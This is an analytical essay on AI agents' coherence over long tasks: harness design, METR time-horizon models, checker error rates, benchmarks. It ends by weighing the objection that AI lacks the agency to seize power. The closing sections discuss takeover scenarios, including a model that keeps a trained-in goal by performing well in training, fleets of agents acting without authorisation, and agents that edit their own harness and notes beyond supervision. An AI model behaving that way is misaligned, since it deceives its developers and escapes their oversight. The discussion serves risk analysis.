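### Absorbed by the model or moved to harder tasks?

One interpretation is that scaffolding is temporary and models gradually take over its work. This can happen through training, since developers now train models to write summaries and continue from them. The ARC-AGI-3 results partly fit this view. GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol in ARC Prize's minimal harness, but it still gained a great deal from a fuller harness.

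Rajasekaran expects useful harness designs to change rather than disappear as models improve, because better models make it possible to build harnesses for harder tasks. In his experience, an evaluator is worth its cost when a task is just beyond what the model does reliably alone. His applications were near that limit for Opus 4.5, and the evaluator found problems throughout them. Opus 4.6 could do more reliably alone, so the evaluator became an unnecessary expense for some parts of an application but still helped with the hardest parts.

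Rajasekaran is probably right about what developers will do, but that is weak evidence of a deep limit. Developers build harnesses for tasks that models can't yet do alone, so they would keep building them even if every old weakness had vanished. If there were a deep limit, the same failure should keep coming back as tasks grow. Something like that happened with the music program, where the builder presented unfinished work as finished, as agents had done in Anthropic's earlier harness. This time, though, it had first built most of a large application in one go.

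Some parts of a harness will probably remain however good models get. A model can learn when to write something down, but it needs somewhere to keep the notes and a way to resume after a crash. Anthropic designed Managed Agents on this assumption. The permanent parts are a stored log of the session and a place to run code, while the rules for what goes into the context window are in a harness that developers can replace. Old scaffolding can also limit a better model. Anthropic at first gave each agent a single container because earlier models couldn't handle several, but later found that this had become the limitation.

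### Why the model and the harness are hard to separate

Developers increasingly train models and harnesses together, which makes the two harder to separate than these interpretations assume. Cognition took Sonnet 4.5's note-taking as a sign that Anthropic had trained it to store information outside its context. *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible* (Kellogg, 2025) went further, suggesting that Anthropic had in effect trained Claude Code into the model, because the model used files and summaries much as Claude Code does. Both claims are guesses based on the model's behaviour. If they are right, part of the apparent improvement in the model comes from training it to do what a harness used to do.

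This makes it harder to say how much of an improvement belongs to the model. Let $S(m, h)$ be the score of model $m$ in harness $h$. Replacing an old model $m_1$ with a new one $m_2$ produces one gain in harness $h_1$ and another in harness $h_2$. The difference between these gains is

$$\big[S(m_2,h_2)-S(m_1,h_2)\big]-\big[S(m_2,h_1)-S(m_1,h_1)\big]$$

A newer model brings the same improvement in either harness if switching harnesses changes the old and new models' scores by the same amount. On CORE-Bench, moving to Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score by 36 points and lowered Opus 4.1's by almost 10. The two changes differ by about 46 points, or 36 if the older model's loss was only noise.

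The same doubt applies to Anthropic's sequence, because the company trains Claude and also writes the harnesses from which it removed parts. Opus 4.6 may have worked for two hours without stages because it is more coherent in general, or because it was trained in a similar harness. The distinction matters only for predicting how the model behaves outside that harness. METR's results are a better guide to that, since they come from a simple harness that the model's developer didn't build.

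## Do errors build up even when memory is well managed?

The strongest technical argument for a deep limit is that even an agent that remembers everything still makes mistakes, and on a long enough task one of them will probably ruin the result. If each step succeeds with probability $p$ and a single failure ruins the task, a task of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p^n$. At 99% per step, that is 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, liken these assumptions to those in a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, each depending on the ones before it.) If this argument is right, better notes and summaries can only delay failure.

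### A constant failure rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to METR's data. He supposed that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute that a person would need for the task. The chance of success on a task of length $t$ is then

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

where $T_{50}$ is the 50% time horizon. It works like the half-life of a radioactive atom, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

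In Ord's explanation, a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. If this model fits the data well, that would also suggest that agents rarely recover from earlier mistakes.

The formula fixes the ratio between time horizons at different success rates. For 80%, it gives

$$T_{80} = T_{50} \times \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32\,T_{50}$$

and the 99% time horizon is only about a seventieth of $T_{50}$. In METR's original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had time horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. That ratio of 0.25 was within the margin of error. Ord judged that his curves fitted six agents about as well overall as METR's logistic curves, with one parameter fewer.

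People didn't fit the formula. Their success rate was about 50% on 1.5-hour tasks and above 20% on 12-hour tasks, where the formula gives 0.4%. (Ord's paper has 6.25%, apparently an arithmetic error.) People may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. But the data also mix people of different ability, which would make the average success rate fall more slowly even if each person failed at a constant rate.

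### Opus 4.5's two time horizons

Claude Opus 4.5 fitted the formula much worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet had. With a $T_{50}$ of 4 hours 49 minutes, the formula predicts an 80% time horizon of about 93 minutes. METR's announcement, quoted in the LessWrong thread *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, gave only 27 minutes on the original set of tasks, which is 0.09 times the $T_{50}$.

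METR attributed the gap to a flatter success curve, because Opus did comparatively well on longer tasks. According to comments in the thread, it solved about a quarter of the two- to four-hour tasks, many of which were in cybersecurity, but about half of the four- to 16-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate can't produce more success on longer tasks, so the kind of task must matter as well as its length.

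A mix of easy and hard tasks could account for much of the mismatch. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours on half of its tasks and ten minutes on the other half. Its average success rate is 47% on one-hour tasks and 25% on ten-hour tasks. If every task had the same failure rate, a 47% success rate at one hour would fall to 0.06% at ten. The 80% time horizon of this mix is about a sixth of its 50% time horizon, even though the failure rate is constant within each task.

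METR has evidence of such a mix from tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them and always failed on another third, while its results on the remaining third varied between attempts.

Measurement problems also widen the gap between the 50% and 80% time horizons. Opus 4.6's occasional failures on very easy tasks, which inflated its 50% horizon, also shorten its 80% horizon, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Errors in estimated task length lower the 80% horizon too, since an agent may fail a task listed as short that is really long. The ratio of Opus 4.6's 80% horizon to its 50% horizon was about 0.10. Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success raises it to at least 0.22, and adjusting for errors in task length raises it to about 0.17. Both adjustments move the ratio towards 0.32,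 though METR is very unsure of the second.

### Does the failure rate fall during a task?

The failure rate might instead fall as an agent gets further into a task. Hamilton (2026), in a blog post, fitted METR's data with a curve that allows for this:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^{\kappa}}$$

If $\kappa$ is 1, this is Ord's formula. If it is below 1, an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets into a task. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. This convinced Ord, who abandoned the constant rate in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Opus 4.5 still puzzled him, because its fitted $\kappa$ was similar to other models'. A $\kappa$ of 0.6 implies a ratio of 0.15, which doesn't fully explain Opus 4.5's ratio of 0.09.

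Hamilton's curve also fits no better than METR's logistic curve. The two nearly agree around 50% success but differ greatly at high reliability. Ord estimates that the 99% time horizon is a twentieth as long on Hamilton's curve as on METR's. The data therefore hardly show how long a task an agent can complete with 99% reliability.

Ord may have abandoned the assumption of a constant failure rate too quickly. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can always produce success curves of this shape. The curves therefore rule out a single constant failure rate for all tasks, but they don't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works.

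These disagreements affect the predicted success rates more than the practical conclusion. An agent with a $T_{50}$ of one hour completes a ten-hour task about 0.1% of the time under Ord's formula, and about 6% of the time if $\kappa$ is 0.6. Either way, it will usually fail if it has to do the whole task in one attempt.

### Splitting the task and checking each part

A harness can split the task into ten one-hour parts and have the agent redo each part until a checker accepts it. If the agent gets each part right half the time and the checker is perfect, the project always succeeds eventually, after an average of 20 attempts across the ten parts. Under Ord's formula, the harness alone would raise the chance of success from 0.1% to 100%, with twice as much work on average as doing every part once.

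Real checkers let some bad work through. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt is good and $f$ the share of bad attempts that the checker passes. Among accepted parts, the share that are good is

$$q = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

and a project of $n$ parts succeeds with probability $q^n$. With $p$ at 0.5 and $f$ at 0.1, $q$ is 0.909, and all ten parts are good about 39% of the time.

| Bad parts the checker passes | Ten parts, each attempt 50% likely to succeed | Ten parts, each attempt 90% likely to succeed | 100 parts, each attempt 50% likely to succeed |
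|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 91% | 99% | 37% |
| 10% | 39% | 90% | 0.007% |
| All (no checking) | 0.1% | 35% | Practically zero |

The bottleneck has moved from doing the work to checking it. A project ten times longer needs a checker with about a tenth of the miss rate to keep the same chance of success. A better agent also helps, because fewer bad parts reach the checker. If the checker misses 10% of bad parts, raising the agent's success rate from 50% to 90% helps nearly as much as switching to a checker that misses 1%.

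Cutting the task into smaller pieces helps less than you might expect. If the checker still misses a share $f$ of the failures, then as the pieces shrink, the chance of success approaches

$$2^{-f\,t/T_{50}}$$

A checker that misses a tenth of failures can therefore lengthen the agent's half-life at most tenfold. The ten-hour task would then have at most a 50% chance of success, even if it were split into hundreds of small parts.

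Neither Cognition nor Anthropic's Rajasekaran gives a value for $f$ in the accounts of checkers described earlier. They report bugs the checkers found, but the share of bugs the checkers missed can't be calculated from that.

### Where the calculation is too generous

The calculation assumes that each retry is independent of earlier attempts, that the checker never rejects good work, and that the parts are separable, but any of these assumptions can be wrong.

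GPT-5's results show how badly retries can depend on one another. If an agent always fails a third of the parts, a perfect checker will reject those parts forever. The chance that all ten parts are ones the agent can do is

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{10} \approx 2\%$$

If a part keeps failing, the harness could still get past this limit by dividing that part differently or giving it to another model. Running the agent again without either change would waste money. A checker based on the same model may also miss the same fault on every attempt.

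A checker can also be too strict. If it passes 10% of bad parts but rejects half of the good ones, bad parts make up a larger share of those it accepts, and the project's chance of success falls from 39% to 16%.

Separability may be the hardest assumption to meet, and METR's long tasks are designed not to be separable. In large programs, new work can also break parts the checker has already accepted, as happened in Carlini's compiler project. If each new part had a 5% chance of breaking an earlier one unnoticed, a ten-part project would have only a 63% chance of avoiding such damage, even if the checker had judged every part correctly. The harness can reduce this risk by rerunning all the old tests after each change.

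*On Economics of A(S)I Agents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against splitting tasks among agents. If the failure rate falls during a task, each fresh agent starts again at the high early rate, so the post concludes that a single agent that retries will do better. That is true if nobody checks the parts. With a $\kappa$ of 0.6, one agent completes the ten-hour task 6% of the time, while ten unchecked agents in sequence succeed only 0.1% of the time. With perfect checking, however, the single agent needs about 16 attempts at the whole task, or 160 hours of work in human terms, while the split version needs about 20 hours.

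### Do earlier mistakes cause later ones?

The formulas assume that failures occur randomly, at a constant rate. But an agent's mistakes might also make later mistakes more likely, which would make long tasks harder than a constant rate implies.

Zhao uses METR's repeated runs to test whether an agent's failure rate rises during a task. If the rate stays constant within each task, even if it differs between tasks, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed should equal the chance that one run succeeds on tasks twice as long. For the leading models, two successes were typically as likely as one success on tasks only 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. This suggests that the failure rate rises during a task.

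The evidence is fragile. In METR's newer data, no leading model showed a clear effect when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. Runs may also agree because they share the same faulty setup, and Zhao's test for this could easily miss it. Even if the pattern is real, it could mean that human working time understates how hard long tasks are for AI. The work is a preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics. Zhao concludes that answering the question requires experiments that vary the length of the same task.

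Sinha and colleagues had already run a simple experiment of this kind. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −5, the total goes from 0 to 12 to 7. The model needed no plan and no outside knowledge, so the test isolated its ability to carry out instructions.

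Most models were almost perfect on the first step, but by turn 15, Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group, had made an error in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

Context rot was one possible cause, so Sinha and colleagues wrote false histories in which they chose how many of the model's earlier answers were wrong. With an error-free history, the largest models (more than 200 billion parameters) were still nearly perfect at turn 100. They did worse as the number of errors rose, even though the history stayed the same length. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and larger models were no less prone to it. The researchers suspect that a model trained to predict likely text continues a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

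The same study found that reasoning before answering removed this effect. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. This weakens the case for the deep limit, which the effect seemed to support because even perfect memory would preserve the mistakes. Deleting old turns also helped models that didn't reason, so a context reset might protect an agent from its past errors as well as from context rot. Telling models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

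Reinforcement learning may have taught the reasoning models to aim for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern. They may also have been less prone to the problem because they didn't see their reasoning from earlier turns. If so, keeping that reasoning, which greatly raised scores on ARC-AGI-3, could bring some of the problem back, though Sinha and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this.

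Reasoning also let models do far more steps in a single turn. Without it, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers at once. Using reasoning, GPT-5 added 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5's result implies about one error per 10,000 steps, if errors are independent.

LeCun's formula is much less discouraging at such error rates. The number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of success is

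$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

which gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Each tenfold cut in the error rate makes the task about ten times longer, so an improvement that barely shows on a short test can matter a great deal on a long one.

Adding numbers is much simpler than agents' real work, where there are many possible actions and a mistake may ruin every later step or be easy to undo. But Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in three more realistic tests, including GAIA. They describe their results as observations about current models, not inherent properties of transformers.

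### Running a vending machine

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) tested agents on a longer job, managing the money and resources of a simulated vending machine business over a long period. Each subtask is easy, but performance often deteriorated as the simulation went on. The timing of the breakdowns did not correlate with when the context window filled, so a lack of room doesn't seem to have caused them.

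This is some of the better evidence that incoherence isn't only a memory problem. Context rot could still have contributed, since it sets in before the context window is full. The results also date from February 2025, so they are little evidence of how an agent built on a model from late 2026 would perform.

A successor, Vending-Bench 2, extends the job to a simulated year, and a competitive version has several agents run rival machines. These tests judge an agent mainly by how much money it makes. *AutoVend* (2026), a later benchmark of the same kind, cautions that the final outcome reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed. An agent could earn more by setting better prices while still forgetting orders, so a higher balance doesn't necessarily mean better coherence.

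### Is a more capable model a bigger mess?

Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure incoherence differently. They run a model repeatedly on the same question and divide its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

A model has high bias if it gives the same wrong answer every time, and high variance if its answers change from one attempt to the next. The researchers define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. They found that this share rose as models reasoned and acted for longer, even after accounting for task difficulty. In an artificial setting, variance became the main source of error as models grew larger.

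The paper connects this to Sohl-Dickstein's "hot mess" theory from 2023, which holds that the more intelligent an entity is, the less it behaves as if it were pursuing a single goal. If the trend continues, failures on long tasks should look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

However, error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model becomes more reliable. If an older model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a newer one has 0.02 and 0.06, error-incoherence triples from 25% to 75%, even though total error drops by four fifths and variance also falls. A rise in error-incoherence is therefore weak evidence that agents are becoming less able to finish long tasks.

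Variance across runs is also not quite the same as the incoherence that users see on long tasks. An agent could choose a different plan in each of ten runs and follow every one to the end, so its behavior would vary across runs even though each run was coherent. An agent that always stops early would have low variance but still be useless for long tasks.

High variance has an advantage for the harness, because an agent that fails differently each time may succeed on another attempt, and a checker can pick out the good result. Retries can't fix consistent failures. GPT-5's record on METR's tasks suggests that many failures near a model's time horizon are consistent, although pass/fail results don't show whether the agent made the same mistake each time.

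### What newer models have changed

The most pessimistic experimental results largely don't hold for newer models. Sinha and colleagues saw failures after a few steps in models that answered without reasoning, but leading agents now usually reason before they act. Self-conditioning may persist in some form, but it no longer looks like an unavoidable result of predicting text.

The length of task that agents complete reliably has grown more slowly than the headline figures. METR's 50% time horizon grew about twelvefold from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, while the 80% time horizon grew only about fivefold, from 15 minutes to roughly 1 hour 10 minutes. Part of that lag probably comes from the measurement problems described above, and METR had moved to a larger set of tasks between the two measurements. But a similar lag appears in real work. According to Naam, the length of research task that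 OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend had predicted.

A lack of good checkers may be limiting both the training and the use of agents. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Retries are also less useful in those cases, because the harness has no way to select which attempt to keep. Models could build the missing checkers themselves, but the tests they designed for METR suggest they are poor at it so far.

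## Does this evidence answer the objection that AI lacks the agency to seize power?

The agency objection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To seize power, an AI system would have to pursue that goal for a long time and keep adapting as people resisted.
2. AI agents lose coherence on long tasks.
3. A seizure of power by AI is therefore a remote prospect.

If the second premise describes only today's agents, the objection no longer holds once they improve. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein offered a version that would also cover later systems. He proposed that agents become less coherent as they become more intelligent. He argued that pursuing only one well-defined goal is an extremely strong constraint on behaviour, which should be harder for more complex systems to satisfy. In a survey he ran, separate groups of people ranked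 AI models, animals, well-known people and organisations by either intelligence or coherence. Entities that ranked high for intelligence tended to rank low for coherence. He concluded that creating artificial general intelligence was unlikely to lead to superhuman pursuit of a misaligned goal, meaning one its developers did not intend.

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, reject the idea that AI would win by out-planning people in a game of "3-dimensional chess". AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree, ranging from a thermostat, which has very little, to a system that might build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. Many useful systems could fall well short of that extreme. But the essay concedes that people may not be very far along this spectrum either, and they are already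 goal-directed enough to be alarming.

One reply to Sohl-Dickstein is that his conclusion needs another premise, that an agent can harm another only if it plans more coherently than the other does. If that premise were true and power also made agents less coherent, the weak would have nothing to fear from the strong. That is hard to believe, since people dominate other animals despite being, in Sohl-Dickstein's description, a hot mess.

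Sohl-Dickstein has himself suggested how capability and coherence might combine, according to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*:

$$\text{effective capability} \approx \text{total capability} \times \text{share applied coherently}$$

Suppose a person has a total capability of 1 and applies 90% of it coherently, while an AI system has a total capability of 10 and applies only 30% of it coherently. The person's effective capability is 0.9, and the AI system's is 3. For the objection to hold for future systems, coherence would have to fall about as fast as capability rises. A ranking of who seems more coherent can't show that this happens.

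### What the hot mess experiments add

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Sohl-Dickstein and his co-authors used measurements instead of opinions, testing how much of a model's error comes from inconsistency. They note that the usual takeover scenario assumes systems that "remain coherent optimizers over a long horizon", but their results led them to expect failures that look more like industrial accidents. Their blog post imagines an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

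The blogger RobertM objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that this measure is a poor indicator of danger, because a model can count as almost completely incoherent and still rarely make errors.

In the discussion under RobertM's post, one of the paper's authors replied that such a model would still be much safer, because any goal it pursued that it had not learned in training would vary between instances and over time. This matters because a takeover by many instances would require them to want roughly the same thing.

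The author made an exception for models whose training had taught them a harmful goal. The paper separates the two cases by splitting bias into two parts:

$$\text{bias} = \text{bias}_{\text{mesa}} + \text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$$

The first part is how far the model's average behaviour departs from its training objective, and the second is how far that objective departs from what the developers intended. The researchers worry that when developers specify the objective badly, variance and the first part will go to zero as models become more capable, leaving the second part dominant. A highly capable system would then consistently pursue the wrong goal. The paper therefore offers some reassurance about goals that arise by accident, but much less about goals that developers train into a model by mistake.

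The researchers also argued that there is a theoretical reason to expect incoherence, because almost none of the ways a complex system could behave amount to pursuing one fixed goal. RobertM replied, using an answer from Claude Opus 4.5, that almost none amount to writing grammatical English either, yet models write it because developers train them to. The author accepted the comparison and said that developers have to work hard to produce any such property. They are plainly working hard to produce this one, since customers want agents that finish long jobs. The author also conceded that "coherence" was a confusing name for the measure and that some of the claims about superintelligence went too far.

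### Four positions on the long runs

The debate over what the long runs imply for the agency objection turns mostly on where their coherence comes from:

- Incoherence is an engineering deficit, and the long runs show it closing. Anthropic leans this way when it says that the assumptions built into a harness go out of date. RobertM adds that the leading AI companies are all trying to build systems that solve hard problems over long periods.
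- The harness borrows its coherence from people, who supply the goal, the tests and the structure. The criticisms described earlier, by the blog flyingpenguin of Anthropic's harness and by Cognition's Walden Yan of Cursor's browser project, point this way.
- Only the whole system matters, so it is irrelevant whether the coherence is in the model or the software. A commenter under RobertM's post defends this view.
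- Notes cannot replace learning on the job. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) made this argument about AI's usefulness at work, and it applies equally to a long struggle against opponents who learn.

The evidence that long-task incoherence is an engineering problem is strong for the kind of work researchers have measured. Time horizons grew about twelvefold in a year, and Anthropic could remove parts of its harness as its models improved. But most of this evidence comes from tasks with a fixed goal and a reliable way to check the result. Seizing power would have neither, and people would try to prevent it.

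### Do the gains carry over to contested work?

Simulated businesses are a step closer to such conditions because feedback arrives late and no single answer is right. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), for example, a mistake may show up only when customers leave or the company's reputation suffers.

In *YC-Bench* (2026), an agent runs a startup for a simulated year, over hundreds of turns. About a third of its clients are untrustworthy and offer tasks that are bound to fail. The agent can see only the last 20 turns, so it will repeat costly mistakes unless it writes down which clients to avoid. According to *FM-Bench* (2026), the best predictor of success in this test was how agents used their notes. Memory tools can evidently help even in tasks that have no test suite.

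*FM-Bench* simulates a management job with a market that reacts to the agent. If a seller rejects a bid, the hidden asking price goes up, so careless bargaining makes later deals more expensive. Early errors can compound over simulated years.

In *CEO Arena*, Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run competing companies in a market of eight for 500 simulated days. Each agent set prices, bought supplies and decided how much to spend on marketing and research. The researchers compared every agent with a reference policy that ran the same company under the same economic conditions. Across 27 main runs of eight agents, most agents had negative mean returns.

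This is a reason not to assume that success on coding tasks carries over. But it isn't clear evidence of incoherence, because an agent could follow one pricing plan consistently for 500 days and still lose money when its rivals undercut it. A record of the agent's decisions would help show whether it had been incoherent. *MerchantBench* (2026) was designed to examine agents' decisions as well as their business results over 365 simulated days.

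Tasks that software can grade provide more direct evidence of incoherence. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) gives partial credit for progress on long command-line tasks, so researchers can see where an agent got stuck. Agents often failed because they could not sustain progress, verify that they had finished or stay within their budget, even when many of their individual steps were sound. If agents have these problems even when a grader is available, they will probably have them in contested work too.

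Agents in the simulations also face less opposition than they would in a real attempt to seize power. A rival company in *CEO Arena* can take an agent's customers, but it can't read the agent's notes, cut off its computing power or shut it down. On present evidence, the second premise of the objection still holds for contested work. This finding applies to agents built on 2026 models, and none of these benchmarks shows that the weakness will last.

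### Can agents supply their own structure and tests?

If agents' coherence comes from people, whether the objection holds depends on whether agents can stay coherent without that help. In the large projects, people gave the agents structure, tests and a goal, and agents can replace some of these more easily than others.

Structure is the easiest. According to *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a capable coding agent can diagnose faults in its harness and write the repairs, although a small or specialised model needs a stronger one to do this for it. *Self-Harness* (2026) studies a fixed model that proposes limited changes to its own harness, the software that will govern its later behaviour.

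*Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) describes one such procedure. The harness runs each practice task at least twice. The system then compares a successful run with a failed run of the same task, groups the findings that a single change could address, and proposes changes to the prompts or the code. Both runs use the same model and harness, so the comparison is a good way to find failures that better support might have prevented.

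The resulting improvements can be narrow. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 watched another model, LongCat-2.0, work on three tasks in optimising computer systems. Over four rounds, Claude revised the harness's opening instructions, a few standing rules and some small scripts. When the researchers froze the harness and tested it elsewhere, the gains carried over to other tasks of the same kind and to a new model, but not to unrelated kinds of task.

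Tests are harder to replace. A procedure that compares successes with failures needs some way to tell them apart, and on open-ended work there may be none. An agent can sometimes check its work against the world. When ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with coding tools, the model wrote a program to solve a maze game, then added programs to handle combat and moving guards, and another to compare its predictions with what happened on the board. Nobody had to give it a test suite, but the game responded at once and followed fixed rules, so a wrong prediction was easy to spot. An agent that predicts how a government will react to something next year may wait a long time to find out that it was wrong, and even then may not know why.

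People also supplied the goal in every project described earlier. A person could likewise write a harmful goal into the prompt, so it needn't come from the agent's own initiative. The agency objection therefore doesn't rule out the danger from people who want power and are willing to keep an agent on task themselves.

### Does it matter where the coherence is?

The commenter who defends the whole-system view argues that making, carrying out and adapting plans go together with coherence, whether that coherence emerges in larger models, comes from the right harness, or requires a different type of AI. A "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase people use for advanced AI, would have to work together on long projects to be of any use.

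This seems right as a claim about what a system can do. Developers deploy a model together with its harness, and if the system empties someone's bank account, the loss is the same whichever part remembered the plan. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* credits OpenAI and the software engineer Hashimoto with defining an agent as a model plus its harness. An argument that the model alone is incoherent therefore doesn't show that the agent is harmless.

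Whether coherence comes from the harness or the model's weights matters more when people try to stop the system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that goal-directedness requires a persistent state that keeps track of which goal the system has chosen. The paper lists goal-directedness as one of three properties an AI needs to pose the dangers described, so removing it should prevent most kinds of loss of control. A notes file can serve as a persistent state, but people can read, change or delete it more easily than a goal that training has put into the weights. Coherence that comes from the harness is therefore easier to supervise, at least until the agent controls its own files and can edit the harness.

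It is unclear whether a fleet of short sessions counts as one agent. No single session in the compiler project pursued the whole goal, but the fleet behaved in some ways like an agent that did, because the code and tests carried the work from one session to the next. A company persists in much the same way when its staff change. Carlini, not the fleet, chose the goal and kept adjusting the tests, but the fleet would have been just as persistent whoever had chosen it.

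In July 2026, many OpenAI agents acted together without authorisation, so joint action by a fleet is no longer hypothetical.

Copies of one model share the same weights, so a goal from training would be present in every new session, even without notes. A goal that arose by chance in one session would be less likely to spread, if the hot mess researchers are right that such goals vary between instances. A fleet of copies can also reduce its inconsistency. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same science question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, so averaging 16 answers left a sixteenth of the variance. They consider this impractical for agents in the real world, where many actions can't be undone, but a fleet could compare plans before it acts. Averaging had no effect on bias, so if every copy leaned towards the same harmful goal,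 comparing plans would make the fleet pursue it more consistently.

### Can notes replace learning on the job?

Patel compares users who try to teach a language model by improving its instructions to a teacher who tries to teach the saxophone through written notes. A student tries to play, makes a mistake and has to leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes become, because playing well depends on practice that words don't capture.

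He had also seen the problem in software, where Claude Code would sometimes undo an optimisation that he and the agent had worked hard to find, because compaction had removed the reason for it. He expects summaries to work even less well outside programming, where more of a worker's knowledge is tacit. In June 2025, he gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

Patel still considered misaligned superintelligence by 2028 plausible enough to justify preparing for it. He also pointed out that copies of a model could pool what they learned in different jobs, which people can't do, so an AI that learned on the job might become superintelligent quite quickly. If the lack of such learning prevents a takeover now, that protection could disappear fast.

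Two replies, archived with Patel's essay, dispute how long the problem will last. An author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, gave even odds of a solution by the end of 2028, mainly because he expects AI to speed up AI research. In the scenario, developers retrain their models on new experience every week and eventually every day. This would be a clumsy substitute for continuous learning, but it might be enough.

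Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether human learning is so different. He thinks people mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, and that reinforcement learning could do the same for a model. Models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples, but he thinks these are differences of degree that are already shrinking. He also thinks agents usually fail for other reasons, such as confusion. By December 2025, Patel expected early versions of continual learning within a year, but thought human-level learning might take another five to ten years.

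Most benchmarks can't settle whether AI lacks the agency to seize power. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) points out that they score each task independently, so they can't show whether an agent did better on one task because it had done the one before.

Some newer evidence counts against the strongest form of Patel's claim. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) had agents extract short lessons from their own past runs and merge them into guidelines for later ones. A strong model kept improving as it received more guidelines. However, one model completed fewer tasks with all 199 of its guidelines (51.2%) than with a selection of about 29 (55.4%).

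GPT-6 Astra also learned unfamiliar games faster than people. With its developer's memory features, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels in ARC Prize's test, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Nobody had told it the rules, so it must have learned them as it played. But these games are short and have fixed rules, whereas Patel's video editors improve over months by noticing what he and his audience like.

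Other results suggest that agents don't always learn from experience. *EdgeBench* (2026) followed five leading models through 12-hour runs with repeated feedback and found that weaker agents often kept exploring broadly after the feedback had ruled a direction out. In the puzzle experiment described earlier, training a model's weights helped with unfamiliar rules, while notes did little or nothing. Notes seem to work well for facts and procedures, but less well for general skill. This limit matters most to the agency objection in a long conflict, where opponents would change their methods and old notes would lose their value.

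### Is coherence enough for a takeover?

Even perfect coherence would not be enough for an agent to seize power. The agent would also need a goal that power would serve and a realistic chance of success. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* describes the threat from superintelligence as a sequence in which systems become more powerful, develop robust goals that are incompatible with human survival, and acquire the capacity to act on them. Staying on task for a week shows little about whether an agent has such goals.

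*A critique of AI takeover scenarios* describes practical obstacles that even a coherent agent would face. More thinking may not speed up scientific research much if experiments take time. New weapons are difficult to develop and build, and it is uncertain whether an AI could manipulate large groups of people. For these reasons, someone who gave up the agency objection could still doubt that an AI could seize power.

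Whether coherence is necessary depends on the kind and the amount. One reply in the Alignment Forum discussion of Barak and Edelman's *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* argues that they focus on long-range planning and neglect other routes to power. In one of these, a model acquires a long-term goal during training and performs well so that further training won't change that goal. Such a model would not have to plan better than people do. It would have to act on the same goal in many separate situations, but it could do this without remembering earlier sessions because the goal would be in its weights.

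How much persistence a system needs to seize power also depends on how much help it has and how long the attempt would take. An agent acting alone against alert opponents might need to adapt for months, and the long runs don't show that agents can do this. But a group of people who wanted power could keep track of the plan themselves and give agents one well-defined job at a time, which would require only the kind of coherence that agents have already shown.
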